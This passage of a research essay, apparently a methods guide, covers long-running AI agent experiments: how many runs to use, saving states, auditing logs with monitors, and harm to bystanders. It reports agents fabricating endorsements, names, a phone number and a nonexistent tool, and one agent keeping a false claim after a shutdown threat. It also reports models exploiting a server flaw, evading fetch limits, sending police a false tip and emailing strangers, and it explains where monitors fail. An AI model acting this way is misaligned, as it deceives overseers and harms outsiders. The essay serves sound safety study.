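| Sleep | The agent chooses how long to wait | Agents sometimes skipped whole days |
| Watcher | The agent writes a program that monitors events and wakes it | Some agents ran out of money early |
| Schedule | A timer wakes the agent, which can change the timer | In forecasting, agents woke too often and became overconfident |

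Some agents failed late in a run. One Claude Haiku agent would have passed a one-week test because it sent its daily digest normally for a week, but it then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

Other agents failed from the start and never recovered. When the task was to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, agents often chose a waiting time at the beginning and kept it. One Qwen agent woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. Another Qwen agent did nothing every time it woke.

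On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same setup explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or waking method did. Some of the difference between runs is luck with individual events, but Jin and colleagues attribute part of it to habits that persist throughout a run. This is a strong reason to divide the budget among more than one run.

They also tried starting three copies at once, using each day's output from whichever had done best so far, and dropping the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. This raised the average score in all six setups they tested on the popularity task, at about 1.6 times the cost. A team looking for surprises should not drop copies by score, because a copy that does nothing for weeks scores worst but may be the one worth understanding. The team could instead drop copies that behave much like another copy.

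ReLiveGym replays a world that does not react to the agent, so customers don't learn that the agent gives in to pressure and suppliers don't remember an unpaid bill. It is therefore better suited to studying forgetting and bad timing than to studying relationships that change over months.

### What further weeks add

Emergence World seems to suggest that long runs are unnecessary. Akkil and colleagues report that their five simulated towns diverged within the first week, and that the broad outcome of each was essentially fixed by then. This is trivially true of the all-Grok town, where everyone died within four days.

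For the other towns, Akkil and colleagues already knew the endings when they interpreted the first week. With only five towns and eleven indicators, some early difference is almost certain to match the final outcomes. A fairer test would be to give someone the first week's logs from new runs and ask them to predict the endings. The mixed town also changed course, with crime rising quickly and then leveling off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents might be enough to explain the leveling off.

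Even if the first week determines a town's broad outcome, later weeks can produce behavior that depends on accumulated material. On day 12 in the mixed town, a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The analysis cited four earlier papers written in the town and made four predictions with probabilities, to be scored later. Lovely also placed 47 bricks in a monument to dead agents. The town had no papers or dead agents on its first day.

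Running an agent for more weeks can also add almost nothing. In an Andon Labs experiment described in The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, each model had its own station. Gemini began as a warm and natural host, but after 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with ironic songs, such as a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with Pitbull's "Timber". Later it settled into a template, and for 84 days in a row its catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" appeared in 99 percent of its broadcasts. Grok repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. Such a loop is a discovery, but a team that sees one could restart the agent after a day or two instead of paying for the other 82 days.

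The Claude station's host became fixated on a shooting by US immigration agents, then turned to labor unions and its own working conditions, and eventually tried to quit. According to The Decoder, Andon Labs thinks the choice of event was "probably arbitrary" and that different news would have led to the same radicalization over another cause. Nobody has tested this, but a replay in the style of ReLiveGym could do so by running several copies of the host, each with news from a different month.

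### One long run or several shorter ones

Suppose a team can afford 400 agent-hours. Some behavior becomes possible only after 40 hours, and only in 30 percent of runs, perhaps because it depends on a particular false note. In those runs, it then has a 0.01 chance of occurring in each hour. If the team divides its hours equally among k runs, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.3 × [1 − 0.99^(400/k − 40)])^k

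The exponent 400/k − 40 is the number of hours in each run after the behavior becomes possible. The expression in square brackets is the chance that it occurs in that time, and multiplying by 0.3 accounts for the runs in which it can never occur. The rest of the formula combines the k runs.

| Number of runs | Hours per run | Hours after the first 40 | Chance of seeing the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
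| 1 | 400 | 360 | 29% |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 42% |
| 3 | 133 | 93 | 45% |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 44% |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 41% |
| 8 | 50 | 10 | 21% |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A single run leaves plenty of time for the behavior, but there is a 70 percent chance that it cannot occur in that run. With eight runs, the behavior is almost certainly possible in at least one, but any such run ends ten hours after the behavior becomes possible.

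The best number of runs depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Best number of runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 45% |
| Possible after 10 hours | 7 | 57% |
| Possible after 100 hours | 2 | 34% |
| Possible in every run | 1 | 97% |
| Chance of 0.1 per hour | 7 | 87% |
| Chance of 0.001 per hour | 1 | 9% |
| Budget of 800 hours | 6 | 70% |

Long runs are better when behaviors are rare or take a long time to appear, but splitting the same hours among more runs is better when runs differ from one another. If the budget doubles, the team should double the number of runs and keep their length the same. Six runs of the current length would have a 70 percent chance of producing surprising behavior, compared with 61 percent for three runs of twice that length.

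A team looking for unknown behavior cannot know any of these numbers, so it should probably mix run lengths. In the original example, one 200-hour run and two 100-hour runs have a 43 percent chance of showing the behavior, almost as good as three equal runs. If the behavior took 150 hours to become possible, the three equal runs could never show it, but the mixed design would still have a 12 percent chance.

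Parallel runs also finish sooner. At eight hours a day, one agent takes 50 days to work 400 hours, while three agents reach the same combined total in about 17. But if the experiment uses real shops, the team would need three leases, one for each agent.

### Copying a saved state

If a team saves the agent's memory and files, along with as much of its environment as possible, it can start several continuations from the same point. In the example, the team would run the first 40 hours once instead of repeating them for each continuation.

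Copying an agent partway through a run helps more if the copies can still differ in whether the behavior is possible. Suppose the team runs one agent for 40 hours, then makes nine copies and runs each for 40 hours. If the first 40 hours determine whether the behavior is possible, it is possible in all nine copies or in none, and the chance of seeing it is 29 percent, the same as for one long run. If this is determined separately in each copy afterwards, the chance is 61 percent. A safer plan is to start three agents, make two copies of each after 40 hours, and run each copy for about 47 hours. The chance is then 45 percent if the first 40 hours determine whether the behavior is possible and 51 percent if this is determined separately in each copy, so this plan does at least as well as three separate runs.

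Teams should save states from the beginning, not only when something looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared much later. A copy made when the symptoms appear already contains the error. The start of a new goal is a good time to save a state.

Copying an agent is riskier when it deals with the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. If Andon Labs restored Mona from the day before it ordered 3,000 gloves, the new copy might order another 3,000. Several copies also cannot share one mailbox or one set of customers without causing confusion. A team should therefore let only one copy act on the world and give the others simulated tools. Surprises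 from the simulated copies are cheaper to produce, but it is less certain that they would occur in a real business.

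## Finding surprises in the logs and tracing their causes

A saved state is useful only if somebody notices a behavior worth going back to. The team then has to check that the behavior really happened and work out what caused it.

### What to record

A log should contain what the agent received as well as what it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides a complete log into inputs (instructions, tools, settings), execution (every model output, tool call, result and error) and outputs (the final answer and how it was graded). Without the full instructions, a reader cannot tell whether an agent broke a rule or never received it. Logs of long runs also need every version of the agent's memory, the exact model version and the sender of each message.

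Error messages can reveal to a model that it is being evaluated. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that this happened in AgentHarm, a safety test whose error messages included a folder named "benchmark". Researchers discovered the problem only later.

Andon Labs tells its reasoning models to write a summary of their reasoning, because some would otherwise produce only tool calls. It also asks each agent every day to reflect on its goals, and tells the agent that nobody else can see its notebook. Andon Labs does read the notebook, so this is another false statement in a setup, and an agent that discovers it is false has reason to doubt its other instructions.

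### Live monitors and later reviews

Andon Labs' staff can read almost every conversation with customers, but not every tool call and line of reasoning, so oversight agents run alongside the shop agents and report obvious misbehavior as it happens. To save money, Andon Labs shows them only a short window of messages at a time, and the windows overlap so that related messages stay together. For example, an oversight agent might read messages 1–50, then 26–75, then 51–100. Any two messages up to 25 apart appear together in at least one window, but most messages are read twice.

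A monitor that reads so few messages at a time often can't check whether a statement is true. If an agent tells a customer that an order has shipped, the evidence may be 300 messages back. Andon Labs therefore also periodically exports the history in overlapping chunks, each long enough to fill a reasoning model's context window. It asks that model to look for any sign of misbehavior. This catches more, but it can still miss a contradiction between two statements that never appear in the same chunk.

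Dubois and colleagues report that automatic reviewers sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading it, describe things that are not in the log, or miss material in the middle of a long transcript. Requiring reviewers to cite the relevant lines makes false descriptions easier to catch.

Their worked example is a search for refusals in the logs of cybersecurity tests. They first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, and it agreed with a researcher's labels on 99.0 percent of 400 samples. When they reviewed the results, they still found a kind of refusal that the definitions had left out, in which agents gave up and called the task unsolvable. A reviewer can therefore apply a definition correctly, as high agreement shows, and still miss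 cases because the definition is incomplete.

A 1 percent error rate can also be large if the behavior is rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 contains the behavior, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 records, the reviewer flags 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the flags are correct. That may be good enough, because a person can check the 1,089 flagged records but not all 100,000. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise anyone looking for rare, serious incidents to worry mainly about missed cases, since false alarms are easy to weed out by hand.

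Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. DeepSeek-V3.2 became so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it "found" the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, but GPT-5 was innocent. Reviewers should therefore reach their verdicts without seeing each other's.

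### The search of 109,000 summaries

The Claude agents' invented partnerships led AI Village to search 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning for intentional deception. Tekofsky reports that the search found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. Earlier, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, AI Village had written that it had not noticed any such cases. Unless all 64 happened after that statement, ordinary viewing had missed at least some of them.

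The 64 cases amount to about one summary in 1,700, but this is not the rate at which agents lie. A case was counted only if the agent stated its intent, the summary preserved that statement, and the search detected it. The emails that prompted the search would not count, because AI Village found no stated intent behind them. For instance, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up engagement figures for a game, it mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning.

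It is also hard to estimate how many cases such a search misses. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some of the records that a reviewer did not flag. But even if someone read 300 random unflagged summaries and found no cases, the search could still have missed up to about 1,090 by the rule of three, or 17 times as many as it found. Planting 50 made-up cases in the logs and counting how many the search finds takes less work, but it measures only how well the search finds cases like those.

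### Behavior without a category

Searching the logs for specific kinds of behavior misses surprises of other kinds. Akkil and colleagues' classifier for Emergence World covered only violence, theft, destruction, deception and hoarding, so even a perfect version would have missed the statistical paper and the brick monument that a Claude agent produced in the mixed town. Similarly, a search for misconduct would miss the App Store agent's decision to hand its status checks to subagents.

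Dubois and colleagues recommend the simplest remedy, an "other" category that requires an explanation. It takes almost no effort to add, but the reviewer still has to recognize something unusual while focusing on the named categories.

A person reading without a checklist can choose more freely what to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, reading only the start and end of some, and looking closely at odd results, such as a success in suspiciously few steps. In a run that lasts months, a team could sample days in the same way, for example by reading the day with the shortest transcript, the most expensive day and a few random ones.

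Clustering covers more of the log. The team can have a language model describe every stretch of the log and group the descriptions, as Li and colleagues did with failures, and then read one example from each group, starting with the smallest group. But an accurate description can omit the surprising detail. For example, "The agent completed Apple's review form" leaves out the invented phone number. Each action that reaches someone outside the experiment should therefore have its own description.

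Publishing the logs lets people with other interests study them. Kapoor and colleagues released theirs partly because the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of words), and any single analysis might miss something notable. Outsiders can also notice what a team has missed. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up an Instagram page for its store, a fan wrote to tell it that it had done neither.

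### Checking each flag

Emergence World shows that checking a claim against the records can narrow it considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50 and flagged 28 cases of deception in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues then compared each case with the town's records of payments, votes, proposals and actions.

| Result | Flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
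| Confirmed | 12 | Flora announced that a new article of the constitution was active, though the town had rejected it |
| False | 7 | Claude agents openly offered credits for votes, which is vote-buying but not a lie |
| Impossible to check | 9 | Vague stories of manipulation that left no trace in the records |

Akkil and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 flags, and 63 percent of those were correct. The figure for all 28 would be 43 percent if the other nine were all wrong and 75 percent if they were all correct.

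Even when the records prove that a statement was false, they can't always prove that it was a lie. In one of the confirmed cases, an agent called Genome said in a message that it had sent one credit, but the transfer had failed two seconds earlier. Genome may have overlooked the failure. In a separate check for misinformation, Akkil and colleagues count a claim about the nonexistent agent Lux as a verified falsehood. But the town's system had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the agent that made the claim may have believed it.

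The breakdown by model also contains an error. Akkil and colleagues report 12 confirmed cases but attribute ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13. They release the logs, so someone else can correct the count.

The number of missed lies is unknown. The classifier flagged every punch, theft and act of arson, but those are easy to recognize because each has its own tool. The classifier received at most 300 characters of each action's details, and when a request to the model failed, the software marked the whole batch as innocent. Up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns went unreviewed because of such failures.

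Several flags can also come from the same surprise. A lie told to five agents produces five flags, and the 29 flags in the all-Claude town came from about six episodes. Eleven of those flags came from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. To count surprises, a team should first group flags into episodes.

### Deception or confusion

A GPT-5 agent told Andon Labs about an Amazon tool that didn't exist, and its behavior is among the hardest to classify. A staff member had asked how it was using Amazon "in a headless mode", meaning through a browser with no visible window. The agent described a script that logged in, filled the cart and left the final click to a person. When he said he didn't think the tool existed and asked whether it was lying, it replied that the script ran on a separate server, so it wasn't on the list of tools he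 could see. It then gave the script a name, five inputs and a sample command. After he threatened to replace it or shut it down, it offered to stop preparing carts, but it never withdrew the claim.

Andon Labs presents this as closer to intentional deception than to an ordinary mistake, and the agent's suspiciously convenient explanation for the missing tool supports that view. But the first question assumed that the agent had an automatic way of using Amazon, so the agent may have guessed at an answer and then treated the guess as fact because it was now part of the conversation.

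It helps to ask separately whether a statement was false, whether the agent had access to the truth, and whether it stated an intent:

| Statement | Evidence that it was false | Did the agent have the truth? | Stated intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome's payment | Record of the failed transfer | Probably, from the error | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.1's claims about a charity | The charity's refusal | Yes, in its memory | None found |
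| GPT-5's Amazon tool | Andon Labs knew which tools it had | Probably, from its list of tools | No reasoning published |
| Names of a pricing team | No such team existed | Yes | Yes |
| App Store agent's phone number | The number is reserved for fiction | Yes, nobody had given it a number | None reported |

In the clearest case, a customer-facing agent running on gpt-oss-20b told an Andon Labs employee that a team of specialists set its prices. When he asked for their names, the agent's reasoning included "We can provide actual names? We don't have." It then made up four names and presented them as real.

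A team could ask fresh copies of the GPT-5 agent, in neutral terms, to list every tool they have. If the copies leave out the Amazon script but describe it to a customer who assumes it exists, they probably have the correct information and are not using it. If they include the script in the list, confusion is more likely.

### What an outcome score leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues checked on their App Store agent every day but discovered only in a later review that it had invented a phone number. The agent had asked for help with its login details, so it could have asked for a phone number too. Their main measure of success, whether Apple published the app, also didn't capture defects in the app. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.

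Scores can also be misleadingly low. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the models had almost never passed the faulty ones reliably. Removing tasks that were merely difficult would also have raised the score, and the researchers had begun their search with tasks that nearly every model failed, so they checked each one by hand.

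The logs also showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two models had similar scores.

### Rerunning from a saved state

Once a team has confirmed a behavior, it can let many copies continue from a state saved just before it, to measure how often the behavior follows. The team can then restart from later points, or change one thing, to find the step at which the behavior became likely. For the Amazon tool, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

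| Where the copies start | Copies that end up claiming to have the tool |
|---|---|
| Before the first question | 4 of 20 |
| After the agent's first answer | 17 of 20 |
| After the same answer, edited to say it has no such tool | 0 of 20 |

On these numbers, the first claim would be an occasional slip, and the agent would have added the later details mostly to defend it. The team could then reword the first question and ask 20 more copies, "How do orders reach Amazon?" If none of them claimed to have the tool, the original wording might have prompted the claim. But a drop from 4 of 20 to none would occur about 11 percent of the time even if the wording had no effect, so testing rare behaviors requires more copies.

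AI Village did a simpler version of this with o3, which often made up placeholder data and later treated it as real. The staff suspected that o3 forgot the data was fake when it condensed its memory. They gave it an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, and when it got stuck, it proposed a made-up name and password. When agents with empty memories had to build personal websites, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe. So o3 made up data even without a long history, though it may have needed one to forget that the data was fake.

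### Removing one factor

Sometimes a later event removes a suspected cause by chance. The Claude agents' false claims about the charity Heifer International seemed to start with one agent's misreading of a rejection. When the same agents later promoted a word game, they had no such misreading to copy but still invented users and testimonials, mostly after each had sent five to ten fairly accurate emails, so the misreading explains what they said about Heifer but not why they made things up.

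The AI Village staff deliberately removed the shared chat when they reran their gaming goal. In the original run, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating. According to Tekofsky, others switched to those games and finished with higher totals than they would have alone. In the rerun, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on.

This is good evidence that the chat caused the switching. It doesn't show which part of the chat mattered, because removing the chat also removed encouragement, complaints and any sense of competition. A narrower test would keep the chat but delete the names of games.

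AI Village has also given some of its goals to a single agent. Tekofsky writes that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. They may still behave differently, since a lone agent can't spread a false belief to others. If a behavior appears in a solo run, it doesn't require other agents. Its absence from one run could be chance, so the team would then need more runs. A behavior that occurs in half of all solo runs would be absent from all five of five runs only 3 percent of the time.

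### Matched controlled tests

A team can also build a small test around the suspected cause. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools, missing files or requests they could only partly fulfill. All showed some deception. They often guessed, simulated a result or quietly switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several created a fake file. These results make it more plausible that a missing phone number was enough to make the App Store agent invent one, but testing this directly would require rerunning that agent.

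Other tests are designed to capture intent before the agent acts. *When Agents Lie* had agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then choose an action in repeated games. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the actions that departed from agents' announcements were already in their private plans.

However, asking for a private plan may encourage agents to scheme. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, address this with a looser simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely, with no prompt to plan and no mention of strategy or deception. Deception still appeared in 28.65 percent of messages among agents whose goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65 percent among competitors.

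### Testing five design choices at once

If a team doesn't know which design choice caused a behavior, it can vary several at once. Suppose it can switch five choices on or off: a vague goal, a minimal scaffold, a mixed population, invited visitors and real money. A half fraction tests only 16 of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, such as those with an odd number of choices on (five runs with one on, ten with three, and one with all five). At 40 agent-hours per run and $10 per agent-hour, this costs $6,400 instead of $12,800, not counting the cost of reading the logs.

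Each choice is on in eight of the 16 runs and off in the other eight, with the remaining choices balanced between the two groups, so every run helps test all five choices. If a behavior appears in six of the eight runs with visitors and one of the eight without, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Across five choices, the probability that at least one shows a difference this large by chance could reach 20 percent. Switching on one choice at a time would require six setups, including the baseline, so 16 runs would allow fewer than three per setup.

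The saving comes at the price of confusing some effects with others:

| Effect the team wants to measure | What the half fraction confuses it with |
|---|---|
| Any single choice | A joint effect of the other four |
| Any pair, such as a vague goal with visitors | A joint effect of the other three |

In these 16 runs, for example, the goal and visitor settings match (both on or both off) exactly when an odd number of the other three settings are on. If the behavior is more common in those runs, either pattern could be responsible. Researchers usually assume that joint effects of three or more settings are small. This assumption is riskier with surprises, because a strange behavior may well occur only when several settings are combined in an unusual way.

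Suppose a behavior needs the first four choices, and real money makes no difference. In the half fraction, it can appear only in the run with all five on, so the team can't tell which choice is unnecessary. Five more runs, each with a different choice switched off, would probably identify it if the behavior occurs reliably. A behavior that needs the first four choices and simulated money would never appear in the half fraction.

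### Claims that need no rerun

One complete, verified log can prove that a behavior is possible. It can also show that a score missed something important, as the App Store log did. And it can rule out a cause that was absent, as the word game did for the misreading of Heifer's email.

Researchers need reruns or some other comparison, not just a log, to tell whether another model would have done the same or whether a different prompt would have prevented the behavior. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one, even when researchers have used statistical controls. For example, a log is enough to show that agents switched games after reading the chat, but researchers need a rerun to show that the agents switched because of it.

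### Records of human intervention

A person's action may also be the cause. Kapoor and colleagues recorded five interventions in their App Store run. They attribute one, for lost login details, to the agent, and the other four to Apple's rules, their own requirement to approve the release, and a crash of OpenClaw. They admit that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgment call, so readers can disagree with it.

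Interventions can hide a behavior as well as cause one. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter customers' exploitative requests, so a week without giveaways may be due to a reminder. In another case, an agent wrote to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer, but a human reviewer blocked the email, so a log of only sent messages would omit it. The log should therefore include blocked actions, the exact words of each reminder, and routine prompts such as Andon Labs' daily request for reflection.

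### When the model is gone

Released logs remain useful after a developer retires a model. Anyone can repeat Akkil and colleagues' audit, count episodes differently or search for a behavior that nobody had thought of in 2026. But researchers can no longer run the original agents under other conditions. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor for each retired model. If the successor behaves differently, the first result may have been a fluke, or the two models may differ.

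Giving the old log to a new model doesn't solve this, because the new model continues a conversation that another model wrote. It might defend a made-up Amazon tool that it would never have invented itself. A team that wants others to be able to rerun its experiment years later should include at least one model whose weights anyone can download and keep, such as gpt-oss-20b.

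## Harm to bystanders and how to limit it

A team can restore an agent from a saved state after a run goes wrong, but it can't take back an email that a stranger has already read. Such strangers are bystanders, people the agents affect who never agreed to take part. The visitors who attacked Ash or haggled with Claudius knew they were dealing with an AI agent, whereas bystanders often learn about an experiment only because it has harmed or inconvenienced them.

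### The kindness emails

For the 2025 holidays, AI Village's staff gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness", which was as vague as most of the project's goals. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers. By 10:43 that morning it had emailed Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. It was considering Linus Torvalds, among others, for its fourth email. Pike posted the message on Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

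In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes how he reconstructed the incident. He saved the transcripts behind AI Village's public replay page and had a coding agent search them for Pike's name. Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address in a public record of his code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email. Opus 4.5 then wrote and sent the six-paragraph email over four short sessions, and confirmed that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

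Opus 4.5 sent the three emails about 15 minutes apart. At that pace, one agent could write to 16 strangers in a four-hour day. GPT-5.2 also sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, an educational nonprofit.

Willison thought the project was an interesting test of what agents do with abstract goals, but he objected that it wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. A month earlier, AI Village had published an account of the false claims in its agents' emails to charities and journalists. Willison thought this account missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. He added that the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" had led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

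Willison also reproduces a reply from Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village. The agents had not emailed many people until recently, Binksmith wrote, so the staff had not worked out how to handle it. They had since changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited emails, and the agents seemed to be complying. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but the reaction was more negative than the staff had predicted. He said the staff should probably have changed the prompt when the agents began writing to organizations about poverty.

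By Christmas, the AI Village team already knew that its agents would write to strangers in bulk, and the thank-you emails added little to that finding. In the autumn, the agents had invented most of their addresses, so most of the emails reached nobody, but this time Opus 4.5 looked for a real address and found one. A team that relies on its agents' incompetence to protect strangers can lose that protection whenever it adds a better model.

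### Charities, journalists and 39 volunteers

Four Claude agents wrote the roughly 300 autumn emails within two weeks. Besides the supposed endorsements from Heifer International, AI Village lists some stranger made-up claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the agents' website loaded, when o3 had done it. Claude Haiku 4.5 told game journalists that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed a word puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful.

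The agents could also have harmed the charity Heifer. Two of its representatives had separately turned the agents down, but the agents then used its name to persuade others. If another charity had believed them and recommended the website to its clients, both the clients and Heifer's reputation would have suffered. A team that lists who might be harmed should therefore include the people and organizations the agents write about, as well as those they write to.

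In the summer of 2025, the agents also designed an experiment on people and recruited 39 participants. Tekofsky reports that the staff stepped in to prevent the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. The participants were not ordinary bystanders, since they had agreed to take part, but people who agree because they expect money or trust a nonexistent approval have not given informed consent. The experiment also lacked a control condition, so it could not have justified much of a burden on anyone. The staff's intervention protected the participants without losing the finding that agents recruiting people for research can get pay and ethics approval wrong.

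### A false tip about a murder

Short automated tests can harm bystanders too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee.
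- They used URL shorteners to evade the limits of their own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

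The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of expected behaviors: somebody has to think of each entry in advance. In an experiment designed to find unexpected behavior, it will also miss some of the harmful behavior. It is safer to control the channel through which an agent affects outsiders. Software that holds every form an agent submits to an outside website would have stopped the tip, even if its programmer had never thought of murder cases.

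Controlling the channel can also fail. Software can easily hold requests that submit forms and allow requests that fetch pages, but on a badly built website, fetching a page can run a command.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. But they learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the tip had reached a detective, the delay would have mattered much more than the wording of the instructions, since Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip the same day.

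Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. OpenAI has imposed a similar limit on training after a series of incidents, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes sandboxes the main protection during research. The Hugging Face break-in in July had shown that agents under evaluation can seriously harm an outside company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. That test no longer gives models internet access by default.

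Researchers who cut off internet access during training probably lose few findings, because nobody is likely to read most of those episodes closely. They can lose more by cutting it off in evaluations, because the behaviors in Anthropic's report came from models with live access. Anthropic could still have found some of those behaviors using saved copies of the same pages. For example, Haiku 4.5 would probably have written the same false tip on a copy whose Submit button sent nothing to the police.

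### Should strangers bear the cost?

Tekofsky argues that agents able to use computers as reliably as people could take over much of people's computer work, so it is valuable to study agents while they are still slow and unreliable. Binksmith adds that AI Village is meant to test how well agents can run a store or organize an event, neither of which they can do without interacting with the real world. On this view, an unwanted thank-you note is a minor harm worth accepting to learn about habits that could do far more harm in a more capable agent.

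The outreach emails took little of the recipients' time. If 40 of the 300 emails arrived and each took two minutes to read and delete, the recipients lost 80 minutes in total. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 300 emails would have needed five hours, so human review would have been a waste if only total time mattered.

But a reviewer agrees to do the work and usually gets paid, while the recipients were never asked. The total also covers only one project. If thousands of groups ran similar experiments, many of their agents would probably choose the same people, because famous programmers with public addresses are easy to find and thank.

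In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects to how Mona, the café's AI agent, dealt with the police and suppliers. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated without seeing the street, and the police sent the application back. When it made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the orders. Willison considers these actions worse than the email to Pike because other people had to spend time correcting the agent's mistakes. He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

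Human café owners also submit bad sketches and change their orders, and suppliers are paid for dealing with difficult customers, so the suppliers' complaint is weaker than Pike's. The police clerk's complaint is stronger, because a member of Andon Labs' staff could have compared the sketch with the street in a few minutes. Staff would still have learned that Mona had drawn a street it had never seen and was ready to submit the drawing.

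The same reasoning applies to the kindness emails. Before Pike received anything, the transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 would choose him, find his address and press Send. Delivering the email showed AI Village only how he and the public would react.

Delivering an email does sometimes affect what an agent does next. If the staff had held every email, Heifer would have had nothing to refuse, and the agents could not have misread its refusals. But the agents also made up endorsements for their word game without receiving any reply.

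### What research ethics requires

The Belmont Report of 1979, the best-known American statement of research ethics, sets out three principles: respect people's ability to decide for themselves, keep risks low in relation to benefits, and distribute burdens and benefits fairly. Under the last principle, researchers should not choose subjects simply because they are easy to reach, which is roughly how Opus 4.5 found Pike.

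The US regulations based on these principles, known as the Common Rule, generally require informed consent and review by an ethics board. A board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, if it would be impracticable without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards. The Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research, so a company or nonprofit that pays for its own agents is often not bound by it.

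Even a team that followed the Common Rule might conclude that the rule did not protect Pike, because it defines human subjects as people about whom researchers obtain information, and AI Village was studying Opus 4.5. A similar question arose after researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux in 2020 to see whether they would accept it. An ethics board decided that this was not research on humans. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 one of them banned contributions from the whole university.

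The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, fits these experiments better. It adapts the Belmont principles to research on computer systems and recommends considering everyone a study could affect, including people who are not subjects.

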